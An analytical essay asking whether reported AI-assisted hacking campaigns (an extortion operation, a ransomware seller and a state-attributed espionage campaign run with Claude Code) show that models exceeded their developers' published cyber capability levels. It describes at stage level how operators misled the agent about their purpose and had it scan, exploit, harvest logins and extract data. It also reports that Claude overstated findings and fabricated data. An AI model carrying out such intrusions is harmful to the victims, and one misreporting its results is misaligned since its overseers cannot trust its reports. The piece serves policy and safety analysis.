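# Do real-world hacking cases show that AI models exceeded their developers' stated cyber capability levels?

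## What cyber levels say and what misuse reports record

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies listing abilities they consider dangerous and promising stronger protections for any model that has them. Nearly all of these policies include hacking, and when a company releases a model, it usually states how close the model comes to having that ability. Since 2025, some of these companies and some computer security firms have also published accounts of criminals and state-backed groups using AI models in real break-ins. Some readers have compared these accounts with the companies' statements and concluded that the models were more capable than their developers had said.

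Whether a hacking case shows that a model exceeded a stated capability level depends heavily on how the developer's policy words that level. The policies describe particular kinds of attack on particular kinds of target, and often include a comparison. Accounts of break-ins rarely contain all the information needed to check whether a case matches the description.

### Frameworks, levels and determinations

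A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and which safeguards those capabilities require. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of these policies require the company to protect a model better against theft and misuse by customers if the model reaches a specified capability.

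A cyber level describes a degree of hacking capability that calls for stronger safeguards or closer study if a model reaches it. A determination is a developer's stated judgement of where a model stands against the developer's framework. It usually appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests.

The developer makes this judgement about its own product. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, staff write up the evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Before releasing a model, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company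 leaders called the Safety Advisory Group carries out the review and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) identifies the decision-maker only as an "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, argues that even the April 2026 revision doesn't specify who is responsible for which decision or who can block a release. All three companies provide for outside advice, but none of their policies gives an outsider the final decision. That may help explain why people look to crime reports for an independent check.

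Anthropic also undertakes to show that a model is safely below a threshold, and if it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it. Its determinations therefore often express doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025, the company applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger of the two sets of safeguards it used that year, because it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It did not claim to have found that the model posed those risks. In August 2026 OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the upper of its two levels, in an unreleased model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level.

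### The wording in force in 2025

Anthropic's policy named two fields in which a model's abilities would trigger a higher ASL: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic instead put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of capabilities that "require significant investigation and may require stronger safeguards". It defined these operations as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", "developing complex malware" and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit chain uses several flaws in succession.

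Under the Cyber Operations entry, Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release, record notable results, and consider releasing strong cyber models in phases or to selected users. It declined to set a threshold in advance because it reasoned that, by the time models had these abilities, their value to defenders might make the higher safeguards unnecessary. A Claude model could therefore have fully matched the Cyber Operations description in 2025 without triggering ASL-3.

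OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, requires robust safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its High cyber level. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways to do so. The model could automate "end-to-end" attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or it could automatically find and exploit software flaws that are useful in real operations. A hardened target is one whose owner has taken sensible precautions.

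The Critical level is much higher. A model reaches it if it can, "without human intervention", develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Both levels are based on a definition of severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

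The High level is not precisely defined. OpenAI introduced the two ways to reach it with the word "including", which leaves room for others, and did not define "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the document, calls the level vague and objects to its reliance on automation, since AI might multiply what human attackers can do long before it automates their work. That objection matters for the cases from 2025 onward because people stayed in charge in most of them.

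Google DeepMind changed the wording of its cyber levels during 2025. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in force from February to September, defined two levels. A model reached the "autonomy" level if an attacker could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on "organizations with a limited security posture". It reached the "uplift" level if it could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and thereby cut the cost or resources they take by "an order of magnitude or more". High-impact attacks included stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organisation and causing large, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure.

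Google DeepMind's Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, kept only the second level and reworded it. A model now reaches that level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The new version dropped the tenfold figure and the autonomy level. The autonomy level had covered cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations, the closest any of the three companies came in 2025 to describing ordinary cybercrime. After September, Google DeepMind had no cyber level that a wave of automated attacks on small firms would clearly meet unless the total damage became severe.

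Each level applies only to the company that wrote it. An intrusion carried out with Claude cannot count as exceeding Google's level, although it may show what models of that generation could do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' own industry body, finds two ideas in most descriptions of cyber levels: help that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and entire attacks that an AI system carries out without a human. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled what counts as "significant" help, which leaves developers to use their judgement, or how much evidence is needed to decide that a model has crossed a level. Both gaps make it hard to tell whether a real break-in meets the description of a level.

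Developers also use different baselines for uplift, which is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind measured its uplift level against the AI technology and tools of 2024. In September, it measured against a world without generative AI. When OpenAI decides whether a field belongs in its framework, it asks whether existing tools, such as those of 2021, could already bring about the harm. If a gang in the summer of 2025 used a model slightly better than those of the year before, the model would have given it almost no uplift over the tools of 2024, but perhaps a great deal compared with a world without generative AI.

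### The three threat models that Anthropic tracked

Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold to test against, so Anthropic set out three threat models in the Sonnet 4.5 card instead. A threat model is a detailed account of who might do what harm and by what means. All three concern very large and possibly catastrophic consequences.

- More high-consequence attacks by weak actors. Groups with few resources and little skill, and no state behind them, begin to carry out attacks that used to be beyond them. Anthropic expects this to require substantial automation of most parts of an attack.
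- Many more low-consequence attacks. Anthropic's example is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, at a scale dramatically greater than is possible today. This calls for a good deal of automated scouting and attacking, and sometimes for moderately sophisticated malicious code.
- Uplift to the most advanced groups. Here the attackers are already expert, states included, and the model makes their worst attacks more frequent or more damaging. The field calls such groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs.

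In the third case, Anthropic notes that a model helping expert attackers might need to produce only a small part of an attack, provided that part is sophisticated enough. A larger share of the work therefore does not necessarily make a model more dangerous, and a report that AI did most of the labour in an operation is relevant mainly to the first two threat models. The Frontier Model Forum observes that frameworks in general contain little about highly skilled attackers, so Anthropic was watching for something that most published levels leave out.

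The second threat model concerns the total number of attacks, so one extortion campaign cannot show that the number of such campaigns has increased dramatically. The forum lists as an open question how to weigh help spread across many novices against help that lets one actor carry out an enormous attack.

Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.5 against these three stories and concluded that current models, Sonnet 4.5 among them, still lacked the ability to "substantially increase" how often hacking causes catastrophes or how large they are. The evidence came from hacking puzzles and from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers check whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Anthropic's ranges had 25 to 50 machines each.

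### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide a break-in into stages, and many call this sequence the kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers base their threat models on an established scheme of this kind, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, or the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The schemes divide the sequence differently, but the order of events is roughly the same in each.

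In most recent cases, the AI is a coding agent, which is a model that runs commands and edits files in a loop to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. Like a human intruder, the agent tries something, reads the result, decides on a next step and tries again.

An attack begins with reconnaissance. The attackers choose targets and find out which of the targets' machines face the internet, what software runs on them and who works at each organization. Much of this is tedious reading of long outputs, and an agent can do it for many targets at once. The attackers then gain initial access through a stolen password, a deceptive message or a software flaw. An agent can draft the message or adapt a published attack on a known flaw. Finding a previously unknown flaw is far harder, and this task appears repeatedly in the 2025 levels.

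Once inside, the intruders set up a way to get back in and a channel for sending instructions. An agent can write or alter the programs needed for both. The intruders then collect passwords, gain wider permissions and move from one machine to the next until they reach something valuable. This stage requires the longest chain of decisions in unfamiliar surroundings, and cyber ranges exist largely to test it. Next, the intruders copy data out, and an agent is useful here because it can read and sort documents quickly. Finally, they carry out their aim, whether spying, extortion or destruction.

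A statement that an agent took part in every stage of an attack does not establish how capable it was, because some stages are harder than others and a careless victim makes all of them easier. Google DeepMind noted in February 2025 that people with limited expertise could already carry out harmful attacks on weakly defended organisations. Automation would change the cost of those attacks rather than make them possible. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to identify the steps that stop attackers today and ask whether a model helps with them.

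### What a misuse report contains

A misuse report is a developer's or security firm's published account of people using an AI model for harm. It typically describes who the operators seem to have been, what kinds of organisation they attacked, which stages of the attack they used the model for and what the publisher did in response. Anthropic gives each group it tracks a GTG number, such as GTG-1002 for the Chinese state group to which it attributed a 2025 espionage campaign. Publishers usually leave out victims' names, the exact instructions and technical details, for good reasons, but this makes the reports hard to check.

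The two kinds of publisher see different parts of an operation. A developer can read what the operators typed and what the model answered, and if they used a coding agent, it can also see the commands the agent ran and their results. It cannot see the tools the operators ran themselves, the models they used from other companies, their planning, or any experience they already had. It also cannot always tell whether a success that the model reported was real.

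A security firm mostly starts from the victim's machines or from files the attackers left exposed. This gives it better evidence of what happened, but often worse evidence of the model's role. The firm may recognise that a model wrote the code without knowing which model it was, how often it failed first, or how much a person corrected.

Uplift means how much better people do with a model than they would have done without it, but neither publisher can observe the same people attempting the same operation without the model. Both also report only on operations that somebody noticed, so their reports are a poor guide to how common such attacks are or how good the best of them have been.

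The dispute over misuse reports is about operations that people directed. In another kind of incident, an AI agent attacks systems that nobody told it to attack, during a test or in training. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models that cause harm autonomously. An incident of the second kind may be better evidence of raw capability than a misuse report, because there is no skilled criminal whose talent might explain the result. But the developer may have switched off safeguards for the test or supplied more computing power than a gang could afford, and the main worry in such a case is the agent's conduct.

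### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that a break-in exposes an understated model runs like this:

1. The operation did X.
2. The model supplied the capability for X.
3. X meets the cyber level in the developer's framework.
4. The determination in force at the time said that the model was below that level.

If all four premises are true, the determination was wrong. Misuse reports provide evidence mostly about the first premise and partly about the second. Checking the third requires the framework, and checking the fourth requires the system card.

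Developers' own testing commitments weaken one answer they might give to the second premise, that the attackers' scaffold did the hard part. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its records and chains its tasks together, and a good one can make a mediocre model look impressive. But Anthropic committed to allowing in its tests for the scaffolding, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and OpenAI committed to testing with the best scaffolds available. If criminals with an ordinary scaffold got more out of a model than its developer did, that counts against the developer's tests. However, where an experienced operator chose the targets and helped the agent whenever it got stuck, some of the capability for X was the operator's.

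Loose description weakens the third premise most. The statement "The attackers used AI to break into companies" is not enough by itself to satisfy any of the 2025 texts. For OpenAI's High level, one would want to know how well the companies were defended and whether the attack ran from end to end without people. Anthropic's Cyber Operations entry covers "destructive" attacks, which on an ordinary reading excludes quiet theft of secrets, but its example is the kind of hard-to-detect intrusion that spies specialise in, so a reader could cite the same espionage case for either side.

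The fourth premise needs to be rewritten entirely for Anthropic's 2025 models, because Anthropic had set no cyber threshold for them to fall below. In the system card, Anthropic instead made a statement about catastrophic events. Evidence that a model helped a criminal break into a system would not contradict that statement unless it also showed that the model could substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophes.

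Developers distinguish between a model's capability and its use. A framework level describes what a model could contribute to severe harm, which developers estimate using versions that hardly ever refuse, while a misuse report describes what somebody did with the released product. Harmful use can occur far below a level. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many risks of less than severe harm, and Anthropic leaves ordinary abuse to its usage policy. On this view, a criminal's success is primarily a failure of refusals and monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* even predicts that small-scale misuse will probably occur, and be noticed, before any large-scale misuse, in which case the first misuse reports should be expected while models are still below the level. The distinction is sound, but incidents are still relevant to capability, and developers treat them as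 such. Google DeepMind may consult monitoring after release when it judges how near a model is to a level, and the Frontier Model Forum wants incident reports to inform threat models. OpenAI describes any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. A real intrusion can therefore raise the estimate of a model's capability, provided that it shows the model doing something the tests had not shown.

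## The 2025 data extortion campaign run with Claude Code

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their files and demand money for not publishing them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels the operation GTG-2002 and presents it as the main example of "vibe hacking", in which a coding agent carries out the work on the victim's network. Anthropic says it discovered the operation in June, the month after it published its determination for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then its newest models.

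### One operator and 17 organisations

Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations "potentially" affected in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Its shorter post, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says that the criminal "targeted" at least 17. Neither word means that all 17 were breached, and Anthropic did not say how many were. Gizmodo reported that the operation had lasted over three months and that it was unclear how many victims had paid. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that the attacker appeared to be one person outside the United States.

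The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. The agent then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which let staff connect to an office network remotely, and sorted the results by country and technology. During live intrusions, it mapped the victim's network, identified the most important machines and collected passwords. It altered an existing tool to escape detection and tried other approaches when the first ones failed. It also extracted and sorted personal, medical and financial records, along with documents subject to US arms-export controls.

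Finally, the agent read the victims' financial records to work out how much to ask for, drew up plans for making money from the data, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, within two to three days. The operator threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting the victims' files, as ransomware does.

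Much of this work was clerical. Reading stolen financial records, setting a ransom and writing a threatening letter take a gang many hours but no skill at breaking into computers, so a model can do all of it without being an unusually good hacker.

Anthropic did not name the model that ran inside Claude Code. It says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. If the operation had already run for over three months by June, it began before Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out in May, and an older model probably did some of the work. The campaign would then be weaker evidence that the Claude 4 models exceeded the cyber capability level Anthropic stated for them, because a less capable model would have been enough for part of it.

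### The cyber findings for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic informally applied ASL labels to cyber capabilities, although its policy set no threshold for them. "ASL-3" meant capabilities that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones run more operations. "ASL-4" meant substantial help to state-level attackers or a massive increase in the scale of their operations.

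Anthropic attached two scenarios to the informal ASL-3:

- A modest increase in attacks of a known, economically catastrophic kind. A model might help low-level groups against poorly defended targets, or let elite attackers run many operations in parallel.
- A substantial increase in small attacks by unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic put the average damage to a large company at millions or tens of millions of dollars per attack, and the direct cost of all attacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. It considered the main barrier to be the ability to automate or speed up such attacks.

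They closely match the first two of the three threat models Anthropic set out in September for Sonnet 4.5, but the May scenarios were in force when Anthropic found the campaign.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver attacks a deliberately flawed system. The models had a standard set of hacking tools and 30 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solve.

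| Type of challenge | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

These scores add up to 31 of 58 for Opus 4 and 25 of 58 for Sonnet 4. (*From Scripts to Strategy*, a summary by Irregular, the outside firm that worked on the tests, gives the same numbers of solves but a total of 48 challenges.) Difficulty mattered far more than the choice of model. Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges and 3 of the 14 hard ones. Anthropic roughly estimated that a person would need under an hour and a half for an easy challenge and much more than four hours for a hard one.

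Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on three cyber ranges, which it considered its most realistic tests, using Incalmo, a scaffold from a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University. It published no scores for the ranges, saying only that Opus 4 had generally done better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It did not test Sonnet 4 on them.

It concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It also noted that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* adds that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks but still struggled to follow a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

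Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it designed the safeguards with a particular focus on biology. They therefore don't show that Anthropic already considered Opus 4 a dangerous hacking tool. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

### Whether the campaign fits either scenario

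GTG-2002 is a poor match for the first scenario. The criminal, whom Anthropic called sophisticated, already had established methods. The sums were not catastrophic either. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, which is within the range Anthropic gave for the damage from a single average attack on a large company. That total excludes the harm to people whose medical records the criminal stole, but even a generous allowance for that harm doesn't bring the campaign near an economic catastrophe.

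The second scenario is much closer. In May, Anthropic thought the difficulty of automating small attacks was the main barrier to a wave of them. In August, it wrote that a single operator could now achieve "the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". If that is literally true, one criminal had already got past that barrier using Anthropic's own product. This is the best argument the case offers that the May determination was too low.

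However, Anthropic did not report how many organisations this person could attack in a month without Claude, so the size of the uplift is unknown. Automated scanning for weak systems is much older than language models, and an experienced criminal would have had some way of doing it. Evidence on the total number of attacks is also missing, and seventeen organisations add very little to that total when annual losses are at least $100 billion. Anthropic's September wording raised the threshold from a "substantial" increase to a "dramatic" one, although it also stopped requiring that the attackers be unsophisticated.

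The campaign does not seem to have required more hacking skill than Anthropic had found in its tests. Anthropic used its web, cryptography and remote-server challenges partly to gauge "sub-catastrophic risks like ransomware attacks", and noted that even moderate success on the web challenges could mean real uplift, particularly for novices. Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web challenges. A model with that score could plausibly help an experienced criminal steal from poorly defended organisations.

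The inference from those scores to the conclusion is weak because none of the card's tests measured how many poorly defended victims one person could attack with an agent's help. The second scenario depends on that number. Anthropic also stated its conclusion in terms of catastrophic capability, although one of its two scenarios consists of small attacks that do great damage only in total. The May card therefore left the possibility of a prolific lone extortionist largely unexamined.

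Anthropic did not correct this in its next determination, although by then it had known of the campaign for well over a month. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in August for an upgrade to Opus 4, the company concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 because the model already had ASL-3 protections, and it ran only some of its cyber tests. The new model solved 18 of 35 public challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. However, the ASL-3 protections focused mainly on biology, and GTG-2002 resembles one of the ASL-3 cyber scenarios.

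Anthropic responded to the campaign by banning the accounts, starting to build a classifier (an automated screening tool) for this type of activity, and sharing technical details with partners. One would expect these steps from a company that saw the campaign as a failure of safeguards, but Anthropic also drew conclusions about capability. In its August report, it called for new ways of evaluating cyber threats, arguing that a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. In another post, it cited the malicious users it had caught scaling up their operations as one sign of an "inflection point" for AI in cybersecurity.

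### Two accounts of who was in charge

The case's reputation comes largely from how Anthropic first described it. In its August report, Anthropic credited Claude Code with "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to enter a network, what to steal and how to word the demands. According to OODA Loop's brief on an interview with The Verge, *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, Klein went further and said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

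Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the extortion case with quite a different emphasis. The report is about GTG-1002, an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, and compares it with the extortion case. It says that in the earlier case humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations" and that the criminal "began intrusions with compromised VPNs for internal access".

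The two accounts can be partly reconciled. A person can choose the victims and decide when to move on while an agent picks each command, and "end-to-end" may mean only that the agent took part throughout. Taking part throughout would be weak evidence that the agent directed the attack, as another case in the August report shows. A Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases over nine months used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Yet Anthropic described Claude as an adviser and programmer in that case, and the attackers as experts in their own right.

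The claim that Claude made strategic decisions is harder to reconcile with the claim that humans directed the operations. The August report's account of each stage supports the November version. It describes Claude's role in the live intrusions as "real-time assistance" and "guidance" on moving through the network, which implies that a person was being guided. Anthropic cited no new evidence about the case in November, but its purpose had changed from warning of a new kind of crime to presenting a newer operation as an escalation, which gave it a reason to describe the older one more modestly.

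The remark about VPNs is ambiguous. It may mean that the operator already held stolen logins, or that the operator got in through weak gateways that Claude had helped to find. The August report's simulated summary of the agent's work, written by Anthropic's staff, mentions "supplied access details". This favours stolen logins for at least some victims, but a simulation isn't conclusive evidence. If the operator did supply the logins, the agent started inside the victim's outer defences and needed no new flaw to get there. If Claude found the gateways, it did more of the work, but the organisations it targeted were already poorly secured.

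These differences matter because the argument that the model exceeded its determination depends on the model, not the criminal, having supplied the capability. Klein's phrase comes close to implying that it did. The phrase also happens to match the words "end-to-end" in OpenAI's High level, although that level does not apply to Claude. In the November description, a person directed the campaign, perhaps provided the initial access, and could step in when the agent lost its way, which is the weakness Anthropic had reported in July. The campaign would then be consistent with the Claude 4 test results. Anthropic's own stage-by-stage account agrees better with the November description, so it is risky to base a claim about autonomous capability on the August headlines.

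### The ransomware seller

The August report also describes a case with stronger evidence that Claude helped an unskilled criminal, but hardly any evidence of autonomy. A seller based in Britain, labelled GTG-5004, advertised ransomware on criminal forums from at least January 2025, at prices from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software. Anthropic judged that, without Claude, the seller could not write the encryption or evasion features or fix them when they failed. The program grew more elaborate as the seller asked Claude for more features. Anthropic did not describe Claude attacking anyone or say how many buyers or victims there were.

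Here Anthropic had some evidence of uplift, because a user's requests for help can reveal gaps in their knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a skilled user who delegates everything can look unskilled. It is still better than any evidence in the GTG-2002 account, where the operator was experienced from the start.

The quality of the product is less clear. Anthropic wrote in August that it had advanced evasion capabilities, but SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on a later talk by Klein, described what appears to be the same case as a "fairly unsophisticated" ransomware attack. The first advertisements appeared four months before the Claude 4 models were released, so the May determination cannot have been wrong about whichever model first helped the seller.

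Anthropic's scenario of many more small attacks requires a low-skilled attacker using extensive automation. GTG-5004 had little skill and sold a program for other people to use. GTG-2002 used much of that automation, but the person directing it already knew how to hack.

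## The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group

Three months after the extortion report, Anthropic described an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in which it said Claude Code had done most of the hacking. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". If so, the case is better evidence about the model's abilities than the extortion campaign, because human work explains less of the result. But nearly all public knowledge of GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, whose staff have given slightly inconsistent accounts of how the work was divided between Claude and the human operators.

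### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, the same month it published its determination for Sonnet 4.5. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts and notified the affected organisations. Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He testified under oath at a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025 that the company had caught the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

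The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at "as many as four", or about 13 percent of the targets, and reported that the attackers had stolen sensitive information in some of those cases. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

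Most of the attempts therefore failed. Anthropic's report does not explain why. The targets may have had good defences, the model may have got stuck, or bans may have come before the attackers finished. Some coverage also did not distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful articles, opens by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

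Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and activity that followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and that independent agencies had not confirmed it. The attribution matters for judging the model's capability mainly because a state group presumably has skilled people and money, so the model may not account for everything the group achieved.

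As in the extortion case, Anthropic did not name the version of Claude that the attackers used.

### Who did what in the six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The operators used a scaffold (Anthropic calls it a framework) that accepted a target, gave Claude a series of small technical tasks and collected the results.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
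| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations, entered them into the framework and misled Claude about the purpose of the work |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and catalogued hundreds of services, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings before any attack |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
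| 4. Passwords and movement inside the network | Collected logins, worked out where each one gave access and mapped the internal systems | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept detailed records of the whole attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

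Anthropic says the agent's independence grew as an intrusion went on. In its shorter post about the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each of the 30 targets counts as one campaign, people made at most 120 to 180 such decisions in total, and probably far fewer, since an attack that fails early never reaches the later decisions.

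Anthropic describes one intrusion in more detail. Claude scanned the target and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make an organisation's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. After an operator read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began to explore the internal network. The human decision therefore came rather late in the technical work, after Claude had already tested the exploit against the target.

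### What the figure of 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it, but the company's accounts differ on what that percentage measures. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical work", with humans in "strategic supervisory roles", while in the shorter post it is a share of "the campaign". In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks. In his spoken statement, he said that the group had automated that share of the work "that previously required humans to do".

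These quantities can differ greatly, because a campaign also includes choosing whom to spy on and preparing the tools, neither of which is tactical work. The spoken version is closest to a claim about uplift, because it compares the operation with how people would have done it before. But people were already using automatic scanners and password crackers before language models existed, so some of the work no longer required humans.

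Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, the attackers' system sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person typing. Claude also read far more data than it wrote as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that the agent was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. This is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of skill, since an ordinary scanning program also works much faster than a person. A measure based on volume also counts the agent's failed attempts and false findings.

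Claude's share of the tactical work doesn't include what people did outside Claude. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". Its builders had to set up servers, write scripts and connect Claude to outside tools, and CyberScoop notes that each of those connections took planning and programming skill. Klein also told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button". Both descriptions can be accurate, because somebody had to build the framework before a click could start an attack.

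Anthropic's examples allow a rough check on the human share. In the server-side request forgery case, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the combined time was therefore between about 1 percent (2 minutes out of 242) and about 14 percent (10 minutes out of 70). In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take, which gives about the same range.

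Most of this range is below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to humans. Either the operators did more in the parts of the campaign that Anthropic didn't itemise, or the 10 to 20 percent figure measures something other than time.

The figure is a poor measure of control, whatever it counts, because in those two to ten minutes the operator decided whether Claude would break into the organisation at all. Refusing would have taken no longer than approving, and it would have ended the intrusion.

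The operator's reasons for stepping in also matter when judging the model's capability. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the human contributions included "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" An operator who always gives permission, as in the first example, could in principle remove that step without affecting the agent's work. But an agent that needs corrections like the second cannot yet do the job alone. Anthropic did not publish how many interventions were of each kind, so a low total is compatible with a model that rarely needed help or one that needed it at every important point.

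Klein and Graham also estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people. This is more useful than the percentage because it compares the operation with what the same attackers might have needed without Claude. Graham called the estimate preliminary and gave the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of what it was based on, so it doesn't independently support that figure. The estimate also concerns the amount of labour, and ten competent people can attack more organisations than one person can without necessarily being able to break into better-defended ones.

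### False findings, common tools and a custom framework

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data." Claude reported logins that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check every claimed result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

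This admission is hard to reconcile with the timings. Operators would struggle to check every result carefully in two to ten minutes after as much as four hours of machine work. Perhaps they checked only the results they were about to use, or tested logins with their own tools, where Anthropic could not see them. In the second case, humans did a larger share of the work than appears in Anthropic's logs. Claude's false reports of success also make the number of victims less certain. Anthropic says that its investigation "validated" the handful of intrusions, which implies that it did not rely on Claude's reports alone, but it did not describe how.

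The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude operated them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic said the custom part of the framework focused on integration rather than new capabilities. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

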